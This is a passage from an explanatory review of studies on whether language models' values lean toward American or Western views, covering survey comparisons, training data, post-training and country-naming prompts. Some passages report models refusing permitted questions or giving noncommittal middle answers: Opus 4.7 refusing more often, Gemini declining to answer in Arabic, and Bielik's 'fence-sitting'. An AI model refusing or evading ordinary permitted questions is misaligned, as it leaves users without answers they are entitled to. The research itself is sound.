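| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 298.5 | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 245.25 | 145.25 | 195.75 |

In English, the two DeepSeek models were the closest to the United States and the furthest from China, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Both stayed closer to the United States than to China when they answered in Chinese, and even when told in the prompt that they were Chinese. GPT-4.1, an American model, was the only model that closely matched China, and only in Chinese.

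The overall American lean in these results is less trustworthy than the comparison between the companies. Hofstede's formulas add a constant to each dimension, and Luther and Brown chose the constants so that the models' scores would centre on 50. With the country scores that reproduce their distances, a respondent scoring 50 on every dimension would be 109 points from the United States and 159 from China. The constants alone could make the models look about 50 points closer to the United States than to China. That could account for the average difference of 46 points in Chinese, but probably not for all of the 116-point difference in English.

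All six models have the same constants, so any error in them shouldn't make DeepSeek's models look more American than OpenAI's on a given dimension. But Luther and Brown also set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 2. This makes word choice far more random than it usually is in chatbots, and the effect may differ between models.

The results also give little evidence that newer releases are less Western. GPT-4 was the only model closer to China in English, while the much newer GPT-5 was among the closest to the United States.

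### Debate statements, with the opposite conclusion

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work. They took 281 statements from Kialo, an online debate site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Language models scored what agreeing with each statement implied on Hofstede's dimensions, from −2 to 2, and disagreeing received the opposite score. Human annotators checked a sample of these labels and mostly agreed with them.

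Negru and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 from the United States, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 from China. In the main comparison, the American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese. The two groups differed in much the same directions as American and Chinese people do on all six dimensions. For example, the American models generally agreed with banning unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, which Negru and colleagues interpret as acceptance of hierarchy.

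However, this comparison includes only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers. If they gave the same answer to 90 out of 100 statements, the comparison would use only the other ten, and the groups would look like opposites because agreeing and disagreeing with a statement have opposite scores. The direction of the difference is still informative, but its size isn't.

Negru and colleagues also report average scores over all the relevant statements. The table shows these averages for each model when it answers in its developer's language. A higher score means more of the named quality.

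| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Motivation to achieve | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

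On these figures, each model's closest match comes from the other country. The absolute differences over the six dimensions add up to 0.70 between DeepSeek and Llama and 1.51 between Qwen and GPT, compared with 2.39 between the two Chinese models and 2.88 between the two American ones.

The country averages still differ slightly in the expected direction on most dimensions. On indulgence, for example, the two American models average −0.16 and the two Chinese models −0.30, but the Chinese models are 0.81 apart. With only two models from each country, replacing one could easily reverse such a result.

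Negru and colleagues recognize that DeepSeek doesn't fit their conclusion. They suggest that the two Chinese models may represent different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developer had international users in mind. The first suggestion would make their conclusion very hard to disprove, since almost any score could then count as Chinese.

### Political figures

The best evidence that a developer's country matters comes from a study of how models describe famous people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant figures, in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported. A typical request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive its description was on a five-point scale.

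People do ask chatbots about public figures, so this test is more realistic than a questionnaire. Buyl and colleagues also tagged each figure with associated causes, such as human rights or nationalization, which gave 61 average ratings for each combination of model and language.

Models from different regions described these people differently. Western models were more favourable toward figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese differed most over Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, whom the American models described more positively, and over Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, whom the Chinese models described more positively.

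Part of this contrast comes from the language of the prompt, which also affected the ratings within a single model. Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with progressive causes more favourably than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was.

*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study was published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* and quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the study's researchers, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

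The study also includes two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia. On a map of the main differences between models, they were at the extreme end of an axis that runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. They differed from Western models more clearly than the Chinese models did. This is better evidence than AceGPT provides that the region where a model is developed affects its values, since Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place AceGPT on the cultural map.

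But the study doesn't show that Jais or Silma shares the values of people in the Gulf, because nobody asked a sample of Emiratis or Saudis to rate the same figures. The two models, with 30 and 9 billion parameters, were also smaller than most of the others. A region's average also depends partly on which languages its models support.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish between how much models differ from each other and how closely they match people's views. Suppose American models rate a Chinese dissident 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Chinese models rate the same person 0.7, while Americans would say 0.85 and Chinese people 0.4. Buyl and colleagues would report that the Chinese models are less favourable than the American ones, and Haslett and colleagues would report that the Chinese models are much closer to Americans than to Chinese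 people.

Buyl and colleagues subtract the average rating for each cause before comparing regions, so their results are relative to that average. A model can be on the conservative side of their map and still be more liberal than most of the world's population.

The topics also differ. The clearest effects of a Chinese developer concern Hong Kong, dissidents and Communist leaders, on which the Chinese government has strong views. The WVS questions that Haslett and colleagues used are mostly about personal morality and ordinary crime. They had to leave out some questions on security and political regimes because there were no Chinese responses for comparison. A Chinese company may take great care over what its model writes about Tiananmen Square and little over its answers about casual sex, in which case the survey would miss most of the company's influence.

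This explanation is plausible, but no study here has tested it properly. Researchers would need to ask the same models political and personal questions in the same format, and have answers to every question from people in both countries. If the explanation is right, the developer's country should affect the models' answers to political questions much more than their answers to personal ones.

The choice of models explains less. Haslett and colleagues, Buyl and colleagues, and Negru and colleagues all tested 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Its answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people on the moral questionnaire, but they fitted Chinese scores well on the debate statements. DeepSeek's results were more consistent. DeepSeek-V3's answers resembled Americans' on both the WVS questions and Hofstede's survey, and DeepSeek-R1 also differed from Chinese scores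 on the debate statements. Studies that use only DeepSeek will therefore tend to find less Chinese influence than studies that include Qwen.

The answer format may also matter. Haslett and colleagues allowed only a number, whereas Negru and colleagues asked for arguments on both sides before the final answer. The two studies also asked different questions, so their results can't show how much of Qwen's shift came from the format.

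The evidence so far suggests that having a Chinese developer changes how a model handles political subjects more than it changes the model's values in general. When someone in China asks about divorce or raising children, a Chinese model's answers may reflect American values almost as much as an American model's would.

### A model that learned from 46 languages

A developer's country is only a rough guide to its model's training text. BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model, is a better test in this respect because its developers documented that its training text covers 46 languages. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared BLOOM with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen on questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey.

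For each model, they ranked countries by how similar their people's answers were to the model's. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare this ranking with five others, one for each letter of WEIRD. The ranking for "educated", for example, uses average years of schooling. If there are no ties, the correlation is the share of country pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0 means the model is no closer to, say, rich countries than to poor ones.

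| Quality of the country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Industrialized | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

BLOOM and Qwen had the weakest correlations with Western and democratic countries, as the training-mix hypothesis predicts, but all their correlations were still positive. GPT-3.5's correlation with democracy was 0.42, so it was closer to the more democratic country in roughly 71% of pairs. BLOOM's was 0.30, which corresponds to about 65% of pairs. If training on 46 languages caused BLOOM's lower correlation, it removed only a modest part of the skew.

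These figures measure how consistently a model favours certain countries, not how strongly. A model that was only slightly closer to every democracy than to every autocracy would have a very high correlation. The figures also don't show whether Qwen was closer to China than to the United States, so they don't contradict Haslett and colleagues.

Besides covering different languages, BLOOM is older and less capable than the other models, and it may answer more randomly. Random answers could weaken the correlations even if BLOOM has no broader cultural knowledge. Zhou and colleagues don't report a random respondent's score, which would help separate the two explanations.

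Distillation can't be the only reason that models from outside the large American companies have this skew. BLOOM was also closer to WEIRD countries, and it can't have learned from ChatGPT's answers because its developers released it in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT.

A model could also be trained on 46 languages but get most of its text from only a few of them. Text in one language can reflect several cultures. English text includes the opinions of Nigerians and Indians, and Chinese text includes translations of American books. Even a perfectly balanced collection would mostly represent people whose writing ends up online, who are probably younger and better educated than a national survey sample.

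A convincing test would train otherwise identical models on different mixes of text, much as Held and colleagues did with models of different sizes. If doubling the share of Arabic text brought a model's values closer to those of people in Jordan, with the same total amount of text and post-training, the change in mix would be responsible. Researchers can't run this comparison on commercial models whose developers keep the mix secret.

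### Do less WEIRD models endorse more violations of human rights?

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether less WEIRD models are better. They had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted a violation when at least two of the three found a conflict. They then repeated this with regional charters from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

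| Share of answers judged to violate rights | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| South-East Asian charter | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

One study concludes that BLOOM and Qwen were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to give answers that violate human rights, and warns that wider cultural representation may bring more discriminatory beliefs. Some of the answers are disturbing. BLOOM and Llama 3 agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

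But the difference of 2 to 4 points holds only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues call the most WEIRD model, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration. BLOOM had a lower rate than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. Across these five models, the less WEIRD ones did not consistently have more violations. GPT-4 had the fewest under every charter, perhaps because of its post-training.

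The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty in the judgements. In a sample of 150 answers, the judges disagreed with the final human classification about 9% of the time. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM also judged their own answers, which may have favoured them.

Some of the violations aren't endorsements. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But a respondent who says elections are unfair may be describing an abuse, not approving of it.

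Even so, less skew isn't always better. In the survey, only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 91% in New Zealand. But a developer who adds more Tajik text to the training data doesn't have to accept every view in it, because post-training can still change how the model answers particular questions.

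## Does post-training reduce the skew or add to it?

Developers can use post-training to change how a model answers questions about homosexuality or divorce without replacing any of its pre-training text, but they can also add skew accidentally. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary post-training has tended to add skew, though some of the skew was probably there before post-training.

### GPT-3 before most of its post-training

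*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 on an early version of GPT-3, when OpenAI had added content filters but little other post-training. The researchers gave the model laws, speeches and philosophical texts from several countries, asked for summaries, and checked whether each summary kept the values of the original.

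One of the texts came from an Australian firearms law, passed after a gunman killed 35 people in 1996. It describes owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of GPT-3's six summaries kept this idea reasonably well, and one blamed the Greens, a political party. The sixth warned of "the confiscation of all firearms, and the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the law.

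One summary in six is weak evidence, and Johnson and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, not to estimate how common it is. But the problem appeared more often with some other texts. Only three of nine summaries of a passage by Simone de Beauvoir kept its criticism of male dominance. Ten of twenty summaries of a speech by Angela Merkel about refugees changed the values it expressed, for example by calling for limits on immigration.

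Some of these failures may have little to do with culture. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-3 also lost all the values in a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, and one of the two prompts put "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read) after the text. People on internet forums use "tl;dr" to introduce a short summary or a dismissive comment, so GPT-3 may have written what an angry American commenter would write next.

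That would still be a cultural bias, because it depends on whose comments are in the training text, and about 93% of GPT-3's was in English. But support for gun rights and limits on immigration, and hostility to feminism, are more typical of American conservatives, whereas surveys have found that later models give secular and liberal answers. Pre-training may therefore give a model a mixture of American views, and post-training may determine which of them it states by default.

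*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites a finding by David Rozado that fits this account. Most of the chat models he tested leaned left on political questionnaires, while their base versions were comparatively neutral. However, a model that answers almost at random also scores near the centre of a political test, so the base models' neutrality may only mean that they had no stable answers.

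### The same models before and after post-training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, testing nine models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two were base models, Meta's Llama 2 and an early Mistral model. Four were chat models built on these two, and the other three were intermediate versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training.

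Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Nigeria, Brazil, Germany and Australia had all answered. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1. They subtracted the model's agreement with each of the other six countries from its agreement with the United States.

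The table shows this American advantage, in percentage points, for Llama 2 before and after post-training. A negative number means the model's answers agreed more with the other country.

| American advantage over | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other chat models showed similar trends. Both base models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, but all the chat models built on them agreed more with Americans. Agreement with Germany and Australia, relative to the United States, didn't change significantly. Post-training therefore seems to have moved these models toward rich Western countries in general, relative to other countries.

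The models may still have moved closer to Jordanians, but by less than they moved toward Americans. The base models' closeness to Nigeria may be weak evidence of shared values. A small base model may spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, which will resemble any country where people are divided. Post-training usually makes a model's answers firmer, so it may have both exposed an existing Western lean and added to it.

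The evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed. Tao and colleagues tested five of them and found that the mean cultural distance rose with GPT-3.5-turbo, the first to have preference training, but had returned to about GPT-3's level by GPT-4o. Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily increase a model's cultural distance from the world's population.

Ryan and colleagues also found that post-training widened a gap in how well models understood different kinds of English. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by Americans, Indians and Nigerians, and tried to guess the secret word. The base models guessed correctly only about 5% of the time for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, and did about equally well for all three groups. In one version of Mistral, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian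 players.

Training on example answers helped every group, but the gap between groups grew from about one point to as much as 17 points across the models tested. Preference training afterward had much less effect. This suggests that the example answers matter more than the ratings, at least for understanding. Ryan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two stages for Llama 2's official chat model, because Meta hadn't released the intermediate version.

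### Why do models keep mentioning Japan?

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, also trace a bias to supervised fine-tuning, but they measure which countries appear in models' answers, not which values the answers express. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture, none of which names a country, and translated them into 24 languages, for 31,680 questions in all. A typical question is what values shape family life "in region/place", with an instruction for the model to choose the place.

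They put these questions to eight models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another language model then identified the places in each answer, and was 98% accurate on a sample of 264 checks.

The models most often chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. Among other countries, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for Google's Gemini. Japan came up 2,893 times in answers to 10,560 English prompts. Across all languages, the models mentioned Japan as a foreign country 13,261 times and the United States 9,518 times.

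Results from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also suggest that the first clear signs of this preference appear after supervised fine-tuning, not during pre-training. This agrees with what Ryan and colleagues found for varieties of English.

But a model can use Japan as an example without reflecting Japanese values. It might describe a Japanese family's sense of duty to its grandparents and then advise the user to put their own career first. Many of the questions are also about topics unrelated to values, such as rivers, film industries and commodity markets.

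The finding is still relevant because the same process could affect values. Suppose a base model picks Japan 12% of the time and any other country less often. If fine-tuning teaches it to give its single most likely answer, it will pick Japan almost every time, though it has learned nothing new about the world. In the same way, a view that is only slightly more common than others in the pre-training text could become the model's standard answer. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues don't test this explanation.

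### How example answers move a default

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Suppose 18 of the 20 example answers about divorce treat it as an ordinary choice. A model that imitates them closely will do the same in about 90% of its answers on the subject, even if only 70% of the writers in its pre-training text approved of divorce.

Post-training examples that never mention divorce, such as those about summarizing reports or fixing code, may also shift a model's answers about family life. They train the model to write like a polite, well-educated assistant, and people who write that way in the pre-training text may be more liberal than average. This is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by fine-tuning a base model only on examples that don't involve moral or political topics.

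The examples can also come from other language models. Ryan and colleagues list several popular collections that consist of conversations with ChatGPT or answers from GPT-4. Training on them is a form of distillation, so it may also pass on the defaults of OpenAI's models.

Johnson and colleagues describe PALMS, a 2021 OpenAI project in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small set of examples that reflected American and international human rights law, and reported that this significantly changed the model's behaviour. The content of the examples may matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Jinnai in which a model that learned Japanese moral norms from English text did better than one that learned Western norms from Japanese text.

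### How raters move a default

In preference training, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

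The standard theory assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training then looks for a model that earns high scores without moving too far from its fine-tuned version. In the ideal case, this changes the odds of answer A against answer B as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

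β controls how closely training keeps the model to its fine-tuned version. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that accepts divorce, and the fine-tuned model accepts it half the time. Then e^(r_A − r_B) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If β is 1, the new odds are 1.5, and the model accepts divorce 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer that answer. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the new odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, and the model accepts divorce 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the other answer.

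Suppose the developer now replaces half of these raters with people from a country where 60% prefer the other answer. The two answers then get equal scores, so the model keeps whatever default it had after fine-tuning. A more diverse group of raters can therefore stop preference training from adding skew, but it won't necessarily remove existing skew. Real training doesn't reach the ideal result, so the numbers show only the direction and possible size of the effect.

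Developers seldom disclose who their raters are. According to Ryan and colleagues, OpenAI described InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, but most later collections of human ratings came without such information. Ratings can also come from another model. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues tested had learned from GPT-4's judgements.

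Even a strongly biased reward model doesn't always pass its bias on to the chat model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues had the reward model used to train the chat model Starling score each of 181 countries as the answer to 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?" For the countries that Gallup had asked American adults about in 2017, the reward model's ranking correlated with the Americans' ranking at 0.93.

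The chat model didn't adopt this ranking. Its preferences among countries stayed close to those of the other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that preference training has little influence on subjects its prompts don't cover. If few prompts concern divorce, the raters' views on it may hardly matter, and the model's default view will depend mainly on the earlier stages of training.

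### How written principles move a default

A developer can also write down what a good answer should be like and have a model judge or revise answers accordingly. The model's judgements replace some or all of the human ratings, and the rest of the training is much the same. Anthropic calls its version of this method Constitutional AI.

Suppose one principle calls for equal treatment of men and women. An answer telling a wife to obey her husband will get a low score, so training makes it rarer. The model's default answer then moves away from the majority view in some countries, as the developer intended. A principle that calls for even-handedness on contested subjects instead favours answers that present several views or none.

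Johnson and colleagues mention the objection that choosing a constitution favours some moral frameworks over others. It does, but so does choosing raters or example answers. An advantage of written principles is that people in Jordan or Nigeria can at least read them and object, if the developer publishes them.

### Can targeted training correct the skew?

If post-training can add skew, it might also be able to remove some. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 billion. They defined 63 groups of people in China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education. Each model answered the survey question about the importance of God 100 times as a member of each group. Because the models answered as people from specific countries, the study doesn't show what happened to their default answers.

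They compared each model's answers with those of the real group in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at or below k. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10.

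Czolgowski and Iyasele then chose, for each model, the five groups it clearly matched worst. Bielik's were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. They fine-tuned each model on these groups' most common answers to other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. Bielik received 1,180 examples and Qwen 1,003. Training took less than 15 minutes per model because it adjusted only a small number of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged.

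Bielik's distance fell for all five of its target groups, by an average of 17%. Qwen's rose for four of its five, and by an average of 14% across all five. The table shows the mean distance for all the groups in each country, including those the training didn't target. The "after" columns combine the changes Czolgowski and Iyasele report for the target groups and the others.

| Groups | Bielik, before | Bielik, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
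|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (23) | 0.173 | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.520 |
| Slovakia (23) | 0.249 | 0.217 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| United States (17) | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.348 | 0.301 |
| All 63 | 0.232 | 0.245 | 0.357 | 0.375 |

Bielik improved for the Americans it had trained on but became much worse for Chinese people. Its distance from 20 of the 23 Chinese groups rose, and the average change across all 23 was a 50% increase. After training, the five groups it matched worst were all older Chinese people. Bielik also improved for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups, although none of its training examples came from Slovaks. Slovaks and Americans give similar average answers to this question (6.4 and 6.7), whereas the Chinese average is 2.8.

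The training reduced Bielik's skew as measured by the gap between its best-matched and worst-matched countries, which fell from 0.115 to 0.060. But the gap shrank mainly because the model got worse for the country it had matched best, and the average distance over all 63 groups rose slightly. A developer who reported only the gap, or only the five target groups, could present the training as a success.

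Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved bias from one population to another. They also think Bielik learned something general about the American groups, because it improved on a religious question without being trained on any such questions. A simpler explanation is that it learned to give higher numbers for everybody, which would improve its results for Americans and Slovaks and worsen them for Chinese people. Repeating the training with the answer scales reversed would help distinguish these explanations. If Bielik merely copies the size of the numbers, its answers about God should move down.

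Qwen's failure is harder to explain. Its Chinese target groups were mostly secular, yet its answers about God moved further up the scale. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model may be too small to benefit, and cite a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu in which alignment rose steadily with size across Qwen2.5 models. They also suggest that raters had taught Qwen to avoid dismissive answers about religion, but this is speculation because they didn't test a base version of Qwen.

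The study covers one question and three countries, so it can't show that corrective training always has such side effects. Training on examples from many countries might avoid them, since the model would have to give low numbers for Chinese people and high ones for Americans to match its training data. The developer would still have to check results country by country, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did. The average change for Bielik's 58 other groups wasn't statistically significant, and it hid the Chinese losses and the Slovak gains.

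Developers could also train a separate set of extra parameters for each culture. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier project, CultureLLM, that did this with examples based on the World Values Survey. Parameters that suit Americans would do no harm in China, because the provider wouldn't use them there. But the provider has to know which culture a user belongs to, and the default model stays the same for everyone else.

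### When a model becomes neutral but its advice stays the same

Developers also train models to decline questions about contested values, or to present several views without choosing one. This can make a model look less skewed on a survey, because refusals remove divisive questions from the results and neutral answers are never very far from anyone's answer.

Suppose half the people in a country rate divorce as 1 on a 10-point scale of justifiability and the other half rate it as 10, for an average of 5.5. An old model always answers 10. Its successor always answers 5, which is close to the average but is an answer that nobody in the country gives. A study that compares averages will report that the gap shrank from 4.5 points to 0.5, but one that uses the Wasserstein distance will report no change, because both models' answers differ from people's by 4.5 points on average.

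Bielik did something similar before its corrective training. When it answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, about 90% of its answers were 5, a pattern Czolgowski and Iyasele call "fence-sitting". Of the real people in this group, 37% answered 10.

Comparing distributions catches this problem, but it still doesn't show how the model would respond to a user. Suppose a woman writes that her husband's family wants her to give up her job, and asks for help with a reply. In a survey, the old model selects the answer that women have as much right to a job as men, and it helps her write a firm refusal. Its developer then trains the successor to stay neutral when asked for its opinion, so it selects the middle option in the survey. But the woman hasn't asked for its opinion, so the successor may write the same firm refusal unless the training also covered requests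 like hers.

The result for Starling's reward model gives some reason to expect this, because that training also had little effect on subjects outside its prompts. Didenko and colleagues also found that models chose differently when judging other people than when acting for a user.

Claude Opus 4.7 may be a real case, since it showed less skew than Opus 4.6 but also gave middling answers and refused more often. The Ghent researchers asked it only survey questions, so their study doesn't show whether its advice also changed. To find out, researchers could give both versions everyday requests on the same subjects and ask people in several countries which version's advice is closer to what they would say themselves. If people in Bulgaria find Opus 4.7's advice as foreign as Opus 4.6's, the smaller skew in the survey hasn't helped them.

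## Does asking in another language, or naming a country, remove the skew?

When a prompt names a country, a recent model can usually give a fair account of that country's values. This is the best reason to think cultural skew is a shrinking problem. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that naming the country brought OpenAI's then-recent models closer to the values of 71–81% of countries, and later models seem to use the name much better.

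In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested eight models, including three generations of OpenAI models. They used 144 questions from the World Values Survey and asked each model what share of people would choose each answer, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". A score of 1 means the model's shares match a country's survey results exactly. In the rows marked "named", the prompt told the model to pretend to be from that country.

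| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, in English | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| China, in Chinese | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.860 |
| China, in English, named | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.895 |
| China, in Chinese, named | 0.809 | 0.872 | 0.898 |
| Germany, in English | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Germany, in German | 0.814 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Germany, in English, named | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
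| Germany, in German, named | 0.825 | 0.894 | 0.913 |

Naming China in an English prompt removed about 1% of GPT-3.5's error, 5% of GPT-4's and 37% of GPT-5's. The newer models also scored better when the prompt named no country.

But the gap between these two countries grew when the prompt was in English and named neither one. GPT-3.5 matched Germany better than China by 0.018, GPT-4 by 0.032 and GPT-5 by 0.048. Both countries' scores rose, but Germany's rose faster. When the prompt named the country, GPT-5's gap was only 0.018. Two countries are too few to establish a worldwide trend, and Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict people's answers, not to give their own. Still, these results show that a model can become more even-handed when the prompt names a country and less even-handed when it doesn't.

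### Four ways to bring a country into the prompt

A user can mention a country without asking the model to speak for it. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether this matters. They put 101 WVS questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic with Jordan and Spanish with Mexico. Each question came in four versions:

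- in the country's language, with no mention of the country;
- after a statement such as "I am from Jordan";
- with an instruction to answer as if the model were from Jordan;
- with a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer.

The distance between the model's answer and the spread of people's answers runs from 0 to 1. The last four columns of the table show how much each version reduced this distance, compared with asking the plain question in English. A negative number means the model moved further away from people's answers.

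| Model | Distance in English | Language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction cut the distance by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, a tenth for Qwen and 6% for Claude. These reductions may be more impressive than they look, because each model gave a single answer, which can't match a population that disagrees. If people were evenly divided among four ordered options, the best single answer would still be at a distance of 0.33. We don't know the smallest distance that one answer could reach on these questions, so we can't tell how much of the avoidable error remains. Gemini's result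 excludes the 21% of questions for which it gave no usable answer, often because it refused to answer in Arabic.

GPT-5.4's match with a country's answers improved ten times as much when it was asked to predict them as when a user mentioned being from there. It evidently had information about Jordanians or Indians that it mostly didn't use when one of them asked for its view. That isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who mentions their nationality may not want their compatriots' typical answer. But it means that tests of prediction greatly overstate how much a model adapts to its users.

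The largest gains were for countries far from the models' defaults. Jordan gained the most from prediction in three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large gains. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, where its errors were smaller to begin with. Naming the country probably makes a model's errors smaller on average and more equal across countries. However, Qwen got worse for Britain, Canada and the United States, as GPT-4o did for Finland in the earlier study by Tao and colleagues.

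Gains also depended on the subject. All four models improved most clearly on religion, while questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in institutions among Indians than the survey found, and missed the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents.

Models built for a particular language were no better at this. For Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, asking Jais-2, an Arabic model, to predict local answers increased its distance from them by 0.022 on average, while GPT-5.4's distance fell by 0.114. The Hindi model Airavata did about as well as Claude for India, but much worse than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais-2 has only 8 billion parameters, which may explain some of its failure.

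### Does the advice change too?

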